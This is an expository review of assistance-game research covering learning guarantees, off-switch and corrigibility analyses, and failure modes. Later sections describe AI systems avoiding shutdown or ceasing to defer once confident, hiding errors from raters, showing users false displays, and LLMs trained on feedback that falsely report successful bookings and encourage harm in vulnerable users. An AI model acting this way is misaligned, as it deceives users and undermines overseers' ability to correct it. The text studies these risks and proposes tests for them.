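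Turner and colleagues' rule for avoiding side effects also rewards keeping options open, but only because the assistant might still be corrected. Under pure empowerment, the assistant would keep protecting options even after the person had made their wishes clear. The designer also has to decide whose options count, since giving one person more influence can leave another with less.

### What deployed assistants do

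Experiments on open models don't show how companies train their own products. On *CollabLLM*, a web page about research by Wu and colleagues, Microsoft writes that it is "exploring" ways to train language models with users in mind. This describes a research project and leaves open whether any company trains a deployed assistant as a player in an assistance game.

The behaviour of commercial models offers only indirect evidence. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute how rarely models ask questions to training that favours direct answers, and note that larger models asked no more consistently than smaller ones. But GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their developers' newest models, and a model that asks few questions was not necessarily trained one reply at a time. An assistant trained on whole conversations would also answer first if its simulated users noticed every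 mistake and corrected it with little effort.

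## What has been proved, and what the proofs assume

The theorems about assistance games concern much simpler settings than language-model assistants, for which the evidence comes from experiments. Most of the theorems hold only if the person behaves in a particular way. For example, the proof that the modified Bellman update finds an optimal pair of policies assumes that the person never makes mistakes. Other theorems cover learning over many rounds, helping without inferring a reward, choosing what to observe, and accepting correction.

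### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The planning methods for small games compute both players' policies in advance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues let the two players improve their policies over T rounds instead. In each round, the person sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the standard game, θ can change from round to round.

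They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most, given all T preferences. The target is α times that pair's reward, and the main results use α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,690. Two players who earn 6,000 have negative regret, although they earn 3,000 less than the best pair would have. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 63% of the best pair's.

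Trying every pair of policies takes far too long. The person's policy gives an action for each preference, and the assistant's gives a response to each of the person's actions. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ = 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

Given the assistant's policy, however, the person's best policy is easy to find, because for each preference they pick the action that leads to the highest reward. The search therefore has to cover only the assistant's 5⁵ = 3,125 policies. This number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat a policy as a set of pairs, each made up of a human action and the assistant's response. For a person with a given θ, the value of the set is the value of its best pair.

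Adding pairs to such a set brings diminishing returns. A pair worth 0.8 adds 0.2 to the set's value if the best pair so far is worth 0.6, but only 0.1 if the best is worth 0.7. Functions with this property are called submodular, and efficient methods for approximately maximising them already existed.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first solve an easier problem, in which a policy can contain fractions of pairs, and then round the solution to a real policy. The factor of 63% comes from the rounding. Suppose any of five pairs, each for a different human action, would give the person a reward of 1, and the fractional policy contains a fifth of each. In the easier problem, this policy earns the full reward. If the rounding picks each pair independently with probability 1/5, it picks at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. With n pairs and a fraction 1/n of each, this probability falls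 towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows.

No efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the optimum unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. A simple game shows why. A person wants to hear a particular song but can only press one of k buttons, and an assistant can only respond with a playlist. The best policy assigns a playlist to each button so that the k playlists together cover as many songs as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum is NP-hard. The limit applies to the hardest games, so players may do much better in ordinary ones.

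### Why the person's algorithm matters

The two players also have to coordinate without a central planner. In the proof, the person privately runs the method for choosing a joint policy and plays their half of that policy. The assistant runs a standard trial-and-error algorithm for each human action. Whenever the person switches to a new joint policy, the assistant has to relearn its responses. The person switches about √T times, and keeping up with p switches adds about √(pT) to the regret, so regret grows as T^(3/4).

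With a shared code, the person can announce each switch by playing a random string of actions that both players memorised beforehand, then spelling out the assistant's new policy. With five actions each and 10,000 rounds, the string takes 12 rounds and the policy takes five. The assistant no longer has to relearn by trial and error, so regret over T rounds grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee slower growth in every game.

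These rates describe the very long run. The full bound without a code is proportional to

M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(M_A·T) + M_A·M_H·√T,

where M_H and M_A are the numbers of actions. With five actions each, 10,000 rounds and a hidden constant of 1, this is about 270,000, but the total reward can't exceed 10,000. The bound doesn't guarantee any reward at all until about two trillion rounds, or about 260 million with the code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose, so the algorithms may learn much faster than this.

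The assumption about the person is harder to relax. The assistant can use any algorithm that adapts quickly enough, but the person has to follow the prescribed one, which means recalculating a joint policy from all their past preferences. The assistant must also see the reward after every round. In the standard game it never sees the reward, and a real assistant may get only an occasional rating from its user.

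The theorem also requires the sequence of preferences to be independent of what the players do. The guarantee fails if an opponent can choose each preference after studying the players' past behaviour. With ten preferences and nine signals, such an opponent can hold the players to an average reward of ½, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least 0.9. The players then earn less than even 63% of the best pair's reward, which would be at least 0.57. Real preferences aren't chosen to lower the players' reward, but they can change in response to recommendations, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

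### Helping without inferring the objective

An assistant may not need to see the reward if the person keeps adjusting to what it does. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) proved in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* that the assistant can then find the person's optimum by observing only their actions. One possible use is an exoskeleton, whose wearer adjusts their walk to save energy. The device can measure the wearer's movements but not their energy use.

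The person chooses x, the helper chooses u, and only the person knows the cost f(x, u) that both want to minimise. In a poster on the same work, Isa (2026) divides the algorithm into two loops. At the start of each epoch, the helper commits to the rule

u = u₀ + νL(x − x₀),

where (x₀, u₀) is where the last epoch ended, L sets how the helper's action changes with the person's, and ν scales the response. The person then adjusts x for a while to reduce the cost under this rule. Wherever they settle becomes the starting point for the next epoch, when the helper picks another L.

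Suppose the cost is ½x² + ½u², and the players start at x = 0 and u = 1, where the cost is 0.5. The helper sets νL to 1, so u = 1 + x. The person does best at x = −½, which makes u = ½ and lowers the cost to 0.25. The helper then sets νL to −1, so u = −x. The person moves to x = 0, which lowers the cost to 0, although the helper never observed it. A person who responds optimally can't end an epoch worse off, because staying at x₀ would keep the old cost.

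If the helper had kept νL at 1, the players would have stayed at x = −½ and u = ½. The proof therefore includes an assumption about the directions the helper tries, called subspace alignment. It also makes two assumptions about the cost. Its gradient must not change too abruptly, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition must hold:

½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − f*),

for some μ > 0, where f* is the lowest possible cost. The slope is then steep wherever the cost is far above its minimum, so the players can't get stuck on a plateau or in a second-best valley. Many human preferences could violate this. Someone may like two quite different ways of walking and dislike everything in between.

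Under these assumptions, the expected excess cost after k epochs is at most ρᵏ times its starting value, for some ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.8, at most about 11% remains after ten epochs and 1% after twenty. If the person's responses are noisy, the cost stops falling when it reaches a noise floor. A larger ν raises this floor, while a smaller ν slows progress.

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, had tested an earlier version on people recruited online. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius was the cost, ½h² + ½m², where h was the participant's input and m the machine's. In the simplest version of the task, 80 people started from eight points, ten from each. Another 60 people played versions in which they, the machine or both controlled two dimensions. In all four versions, the machine's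 estimate consistently converged to the minimum within ten iterations, much as simulations had predicted.

The experiment is good evidence that people can do what this algorithm requires of them when they can see the cost continuously and know that they should reduce it. Isa and colleagues name the prescribed cost as a key limitation. A wearer may take much longer to notice that an exoskeleton is tiring them.

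The number of trials could also become a problem. The 2025 version tested every entry of the matrix L separately, so each iteration took two trials with one dimension each and five with two each. With the same method, seven dimensions each would take 50 trials per iteration, so ten iterations of 25-second trials would last about three and a half hours. The 2026 algorithm samples one L per epoch instead.

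Because the helper never infers a reward function, it doesn't have to separate preferences from biases. But it still assumes that people settle where their cost function is lowest. If a habit or bias makes them settle elsewhere, the helper will treat that point as their optimum. It also learns only where the optimum is in the current task, so it can't work out what they would want in a new one.

### Changing the situation to learn more

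An assistant that infers a reward can learn faster by changing the choices the person faces. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies an assistant that commits to a policy before each episode and shows it to the person, who then responds. In the main example, the person steers a cart through a maze to collect rewards, and the assistant decides which doors to unlock. Each policy changes the maze, so the person's route gives new evidence about where the rewards are.

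A choice between a safe option and a gamble can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose the assistant knows that someone prefers C to B and B to A, and it sets the value of A at 0 and C at 1. One door leads to B, and another leads to C with probability 0.7 and to A otherwise. A person who acts optimally takes the first door only if B is worth at least 0.7. By changing the probability, the assistant can narrow down the value of B.

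Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that if the person always responds optimally and the assistant can create any environment, a single well-chosen environment reveals the whole reward function, up to its scale and a constant. But the right environment depends on the reward function, which the assistant doesn't know. In practice, the theorem lets the assistant check a guess within one episode, but the assistant still has to find a good guess.

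They therefore also give an algorithm for learning step by step. After each episode, the assistant rules out every reward function under which the person's response would have been suboptimal. It then picks one of the remaining functions at random and plays the best policy for it. The average regret falls to zero under these conditions:

- The person responds optimally and breaks ties at random.
- The assistant sees the person's full policy, including what they would have done in states they never reached.
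- Any wrong reward function that leads the assistant to a bad policy also predicts a response that the person might not give.

The theorem doesn't say how quickly regret falls.

Kleine Büning and colleagues offer a method for an imperfect partner, but without a similar guarantee. The assistant uses Bayesian inference to estimate the reward and the person's β jointly. Planning is also harder, because there may be no policy that is best from every starting state when the partner is Boltzmann-rational, or usually takes the best action but sometimes chooses at random. Standard dynamic programming relies on such a policy existing, so the assistant has to plan approximately.

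They tested both methods in the maze, a 7 × 7 grid with three rewards, and in randomly generated problems with 200 states. The assistant learned much more from watching its partner in new environments than from watching more behaviour in the same one, and this was also true for imperfect partners with β = 10. All the partners were simulated. A real user would rarely know the assistant's whole policy before a task began, and might not respond well to an assistant that kept changing the task to learn more.

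### When an assistant lets a person stop it

The person's choice can also be evidence about a plan the assistant has already made. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering a plan worth U to the person but doesn't know U. The robot can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or defer by proposing the plan and letting the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

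If π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, the robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the expected reward from deferring, and the second is the best the robot can do without asking. The robot should defer if Δ is positive.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −20. The table shows the expected rewards for different beliefs and error rates:

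| Probability that the plan is worth +10 | How often the person decides wrongly | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | Never | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

When the person judges perfectly, deferring is best in both cases, because the person stops the plan exactly when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if the plan could be either good or bad. But in the last row, the robot should not defer, because the person would wrongly block too many good plans.

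The robot's confidence therefore determines how reliable a person's judgment must be for the robot to defer to them. At 60% confidence, it should defer to anyone who errs less than about 43% of the time. At 95%, the limit is 9.5%. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that when the person is imperfect, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

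For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the incentive as

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person can tell good plans from bad ones. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. Sometimes the robot should not defer. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

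A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot received the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it defer more strongly reduced its reward more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot that is too certain to be corrected and one that asks too often to be useful.

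The theorem about rational people also assumes that the robot has no relevant private information. Suppose an assistant could install an update. It knows whether the update has been tested, and only the user knows whether they have a deadline. If there is no deadline, the update is worth 10 whether or not it has been tested. If there is a deadline, a tested update is worth 5 and an untested one −20. All four cases are equally likely, and the assistant can't tell the user whether the update has been tested.

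If the assistant always asks, the user approves on quiet days and refuses on deadline days, for an average reward of 5. If it installs tested updates without asking and asks only about untested ones, the average rises to 6.25. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that optimal assistants in games like this sometimes avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the assistant and the person communicate never lowers their reward, but limited communication can make the assistant defer to the person less often.

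*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a CIRL assistant handles shutdown properly. Among other things, the assistant must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. An assistant that searches thousands of files for a user would often break the first of these requirements, because it sees things the user hasn't seen and may not know what the user knows.

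### Errors the assistant doesn't know about

All of these results assume that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave examples of what can happen if it isn't. In one, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action.

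There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This robot is still uncertain about θ, but the value it calculates is either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the true reward is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The reward in all other cases is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

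Carey then added a shutdown button and tried several ways of making the robot respond to it:

| Design | What a faulty robot does | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| The programmer hard-codes obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the button | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The robot earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
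| Shutting down pays as much as the robot expected from continuing | Shuts down if the detour costs slightly more, and takes it if it pays slightly more | Positive or negative |

The hard-coded button works because the robot's beliefs about the reward no longer matter once the robot reaches the button. The last design is a simple version of utility indifference, which aims to give the robot no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Even a trivial gain from taking the detour defeats this version.

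Checking the robot's model against the person's behaviour doesn't catch every error either. Under one proposal, the robot obeys orders for a trial period and keeps obeying them permanently if its model predicted them badly. But a robot that mistakenly records two different actions as the same one, and always performs the worse of the two, will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the test. It will then choose the worse action indefinitely, which means it will never shut down if shutting down was the better action.

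The examples deliberately break the off-switch theorem's assumptions, so they don't contradict it. They show that being uncertain about some things doesn't protect a robot from mistakes about others. Hadfield-Menell later reached a related result about robots that follow orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely, however many orders it observes. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty, and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

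### Whether deference lasts

Even without a programming error, an assistant's reason to defer weakens as it learns. In the example above, once the robot is 99% sure that the plan is worth +10, it should overrule anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. At 99.9%, the limit is 0.2%. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that, rather than accept correction forever, an uncertain AI would do better to observe people until it has learned all it can and then act without them.

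Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this gap. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, gather information from them and then decide whether to go ahead.

One reply is that the assistant should stop deferring once it knows what people want, because obeying a mistaken order would then only make them worse off, and no rational agent could keep learning from people without ever reaching a conclusion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a similar earlier disagreement over whether an assistant should treat being switched off as evidence about its reward.

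This reply works if the assistant has learned the right thing, but people want an off switch mainly in case it hasn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the dispute between MIRI and the Berkeley centre where much of the work on assistance games began. It imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to consult people about the colour, because it isn't sure which one they prefer, but it is certain that it should make paperclips and so has no reason to let anyone stop it.

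The dispute therefore depends on whether designers can build a prior and a human model that lead to the right answer after enough evidence. If they can, little harm is done when the assistant stops deferring; otherwise, uncertainty about θ only delays the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives reason to doubt that they can, because behaviour alone doesn't determine which human model is right. If preferences keep changing, the assistant would keep some uncertainty and a reason to ask, but only about changes that its model allows for.

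Some researchers would rather not derive obedience from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off for a reward of 0 or tamper with its reward to receive a very high constant one. An assistant that judged outcomes by the person's θ might see no benefit in tampering, so the proof may not apply to every assistance game. The paper instead gives the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority. The agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards, so no amount of confidence about the task can outweigh a shutdown request. Designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, but these might be simpler than everything a person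 wants.

### The guarantees and current practice

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What working systems have |
|---|---|---|
| The modified Bellman update finds an optimal pair of policies | The person knows θ and always takes the best action | Users who make mistakes, and far too many goals to plan for exactly |
| A literal assistant does better than a pragmatic one in the worst case | The assistant is a perfect best response to its model of the person | Assistants whose training only approximates a best response |
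| Average reward approaches at least 63% of the best pair's | The person follows a prescribed algorithm, the assistant sees every reward, and preferences don't react to play | Users who follow no algorithm and rarely give ratings |
| Adaptive play converges to the person's optimum | The person keeps reducing a smooth cost with no false minima, and the helper tries suitable directions | Success with 140 people, who were told what to minimise |
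| The average regret of interactive IRL falls to zero | The person sees the assistant's policy and responds optimally, and the assistant sees the full response | Tests with simulated partners, and no such guarantee for imperfect ones |
| Deferring to a rational person never lowers the expected reward | The robot's belief is correct, it has no private information, and the game has a single decision | Fallible users, who often know less about a plan than the assistant does |

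## Ways it fails and the tests that reveal them

Most guarantees for assistance games assume that there is one person with one fixed θ, that Θ contains this θ, and that both players can see what is happening. When one of these assumptions is false, the assistant keeps updating its belief and acting on it without reporting an error, so designers have to look for each failure deliberately.

### When the real goal is missing

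If Θ leaves out what the person wants, the assistant has to give all its probability to other goals, because the probabilities in a belief always sum to one. In the earlier example of a robot arm carrying a cup, the assistant considers only whether the owner wants the cup low or high. Suppose the owner wants the arm further from their body, and each time they push it away, they also lower it slightly. If the assistant reads each push as a push down, it becomes 88% sure that the owner wants the cup low after one push, 98% after two and 99.8% after three.

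Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, reduced this problem by checking how efficient each push was. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore calculates u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

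where k is the number of dimensions of the push. For a push in two dimensions, 3 units away from the body and 1 unit down, β̂ is 2/(2 × 9) = 0.11. For a push 1 unit down and 0.1 to the side, it is 100. A low value suggests that the person was correcting something the robot doesn't know about, so the robot learns less from the push.

Twelve people corrected a real robot arm in four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot's model left out the feature that participants had to correct. There, the method had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push at full strength. In the other two, where the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because it still had no way to represent what they wanted.

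A later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), had the robot keep a joint belief over θ and β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ, no θ explains the person's behaviour well, and the robot can stop and ask. The paper also suggests that some robots could discard a correction that fits no θ well, but asking seems safer because the person may have been correcting something important.

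The method can still miss the problem when a feature missing from the robot's model is correlated with one the model includes. Twelve people demonstrated how to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature the model lacked. From one starting position, the robot correctly assigned low confidence to every candidate. From another, some demonstrations also kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature the model included, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Demonstrations in more varied situations would help separate the two features. A low β also doesn't prove that a goal is missing, because clumsy users produce low values too.

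In a running system, the warning sign is a user who keeps repeating a correction, or undoing its side effects, while the assistant grows more confident. A designer can test for this by deleting one feature from Θ and asking participants to correct that feature, which should make the assistant less confident. Some tests should use situations in which the deleted feature is correlated with one that remains. In the Minecraft game, an equivalent test would involve a user who wants to build a ship.

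### When one side sees more than the other

A user often can't see everything the assistant sees, and the assistant may be able to change what the user sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as taking an action that leaves the user less informed than another action with otherwise identical effects would. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant with exactly the same reward as the user might interfere.

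An assistant may hide information to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software but can't send a message. If two of six versions are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant hides the other four, the user always succeeds. A user who knows this rule learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that the assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can send messages that take no time or effort and that the user understands. Real messages take time to read, and users can misunderstand them.

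The assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to learn what they want. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers on a cluster. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its main processor. Neither machine has graphics processors, so the choice reveals only the weak preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals the strong preference, which helps with later jobs. When the user picks whatever looks best, this false display can be the assistant's best response. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knew the assistant's policy would still form accurate beliefs. Few real users know the policy, so the display would deceive them. The assistant doesn't need the false display if it and the user can communicate freely in both directions.

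The third reason is that people make mistakes. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better, so the user values the better setting at 4. For a Boltzmann-rational user, the average rewards are:

| | Full page | Summary |
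|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |

The summary is better at β = 1, because the full page makes the user careless when little is at stake, but the full page is better at β = 0.1. An assistant with the wrong β could therefore withhold information that would have helped.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. The user saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw a different attribute of some of them. The assistant could hide products from the user. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the user only one option. When the user chose more carefully, hiding too many products destroyed useful information. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the reward.

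To test for interference, a designer can compare what the assistant showed with what it could just as easily have shown. The designer should also show some participants everything, to check whether filtering improves people's choices. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant has filtered something and letting them override the filtering.

### When ratings depend on appearances

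An assistant trained on ratings has a worse reason to hide things, which is that hiding errors can raise its rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF when the rater sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log, but the assistant can send error messages somewhere the log doesn't record them.

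Suppose half of all installations succeed. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −7 because it takes longer to track down. Logging errors is then worth 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth −0.5. But a rater who sees no message may think the assistant probably never tried to install the software, which would be worth 0. If they put the probability of a hidden failure at 10%, they value the empty log at −0.7, and hiding errors appears to be worth 2.65 on average. RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors unless the rater put that probability above 5/7, or about 71%.

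Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an assistant gives up real reward to look better, for example by proving that an installation worked with a long log that nobody wants to read. They prove that when the situation fully determines what the rater sees, any suboptimal policy that RLHF favours over a truly optimal one must show at least one of these problems.

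An assistant in an assistance game earns reward for what actually happens. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software with logging initially off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the user does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success and the average reward rises to 0.5, so the optimal assistant reveals its errors.

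Modelling what the rater believes after seeing each log can improve RLHF. In three of Lang and colleagues' four small tests, this produced the best policy where standard RLHF had failed. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine the reward. The method also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which is hard outside small examples. A more practical test is to have a second group of raters score the same sessions using the full record. If ordinary ratings rise during training but these scores don't, the assistant is learning to look good to raters who don't see the full record.

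### When preferences change

An assistant that treats θ as constant gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. If the owner of the robot arm pushes it down 20 times and then changes their mind, they have to push it up 21 times before the assistant assigns "high" the greater probability. If the assistant assumes a 1% chance of a change of mind before each push, three pushes up are enough.

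This remedy works for changes that the assistant doesn't cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the assistant's actions can change θ. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects to the first one, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment therefore gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

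Planning less far ahead doesn't always help. Clickbait pleases users immediately but later makes them trust the recommendations less, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences count, including these six:

| What the assistant maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | It converts Bob |
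| Reward as the person judges it at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| Reward as the person judged it at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Reward under the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping them improve those preferences, and may still influence them harmfully |
| The next step's reward only | It shows clickbait |
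| An outcome that every possible version of the person considers no worse than having an inactive assistant | It may be able to do nothing at all, as with Bob |

Every objective had a serious flaw, but the last is still useful as a test because it doesn't require deciding which version of Bob is right. A designer can ask participants, before and after a long period of use, whether they approve of what the assistant did, and compare their answers with those of people who had no assistant. If people approve only afterwards, the designer should check how the assistant changed their minds.

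### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

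In another task, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. It learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their background information and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Even if it gave all of them harmful replies, a test on the whole population would find such replies in only 2% of conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either.

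The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting successful bookings but steered more users away from booking.

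The researchers designed the simulated users to have these weaknesses, so the study shows that such training can produce manipulation but not how often it would with real users. Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits, and its advice changed from appropriate to harmful. A good test would use many such pairs, built from the kinds of conversation used in training, because a general benchmark may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

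### Whether people have a fixed θ at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that reward functions wrongly treat those preferences as static, complete and independent of context and other people. For example, someone choosing between a job abroad and one near their ageing parents may not have decided how much career matters to them relative to family. They may decide only by talking the choice through, perhaps with the assistant. If the assistant starts with a 60% belief that family matters more, it is estimating a preference that doesn't exist yet. The standard definition, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still uses, doesn't allow for preferences that form during the interaction.

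Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help set them.

A defender of assistance games could treat a person's current opinions as part of the state and use a fixed θ to describe how that person wants to be helped to make up their mind. This makes the mathematics work again, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle whose judgment should count when the person's earlier and later selves disagree.

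A better reply is to limit the claim. Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Someone who wants soup, or has a blueprint for a house, has a goal stable enough to learn. Even an assistant that follows agreed standards has to find out which soup the person wants, so beliefs about preferences and well-chosen questions remain useful. Limiting the claim means giving up the idea that one θ could guide an assistant through every part of a person's life. The person is also no longer the only source of the reward, so theorems that assume otherwise don't carry over automatically.

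Designers can check whether a task is narrow enough by asking people to make the same choices on different days, in different contexts, and before and after discussing them. If the answers vary more than ordinary mistakes would explain, a fixed θ is a poor model of that task.

### Several people with different wants

A household robot may have to serve several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people and then maximises a combined measure of their rewards. Each person wants the robot to favour their own preferences, so they may have a reason to mislead it.

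A classic result about voting limits the designer's options when the demonstrations themselves hardly matter to people compared with what the robot does later. In that case, any deterministic method that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. The researchers also looked for misleading demonstrations in a grid world where a robot used maximum-entropy IRL. When two people cared about entirely different features, one of them did better with a misleading demonstration than with an honest one, but honest demonstrations were best when their preferences overlapped.

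In the bandit game, people take turns choosing an option. The robot sees their choices but not their rewards, and it chooses after them. People receive the reward for each option they choose, so choosing a less preferred option to mislead the robot lowers their own reward while teaching. Suppose Ann values options A, B and C at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. A second person always chooses B and a third always chooses C. The robot takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote and breaks ties at random.

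If Ann votes honestly, the three options tie, and she can expect 0.33 from the robot's choice. If she votes for B, it wins and she gets 0.45, a gain of 0.117. If the vote were only an announcement, she would lie. With one demonstration, she gives up 0.05 by choosing B, so she still gains by lying. With five demonstrations, she has to choose B at least three times to change her vote. She would then give up 0.15, more than she would gain, so she does better to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues' general guarantee is more conservative and would require more than 20 demonstrations for preferences like Ann's.

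The protection weakens as the robot does more afterwards. In this example, the robot acts only once. If it acted ten times, Ann would gain 1.17 by lying and still lose only 0.15. An assistant that learns from a few demonstrations and then works for months therefore gives people a strong reason to mislead it. A follow-up paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proves that people reveal their preferences through their work if they have to earn enough of the reward themselves.

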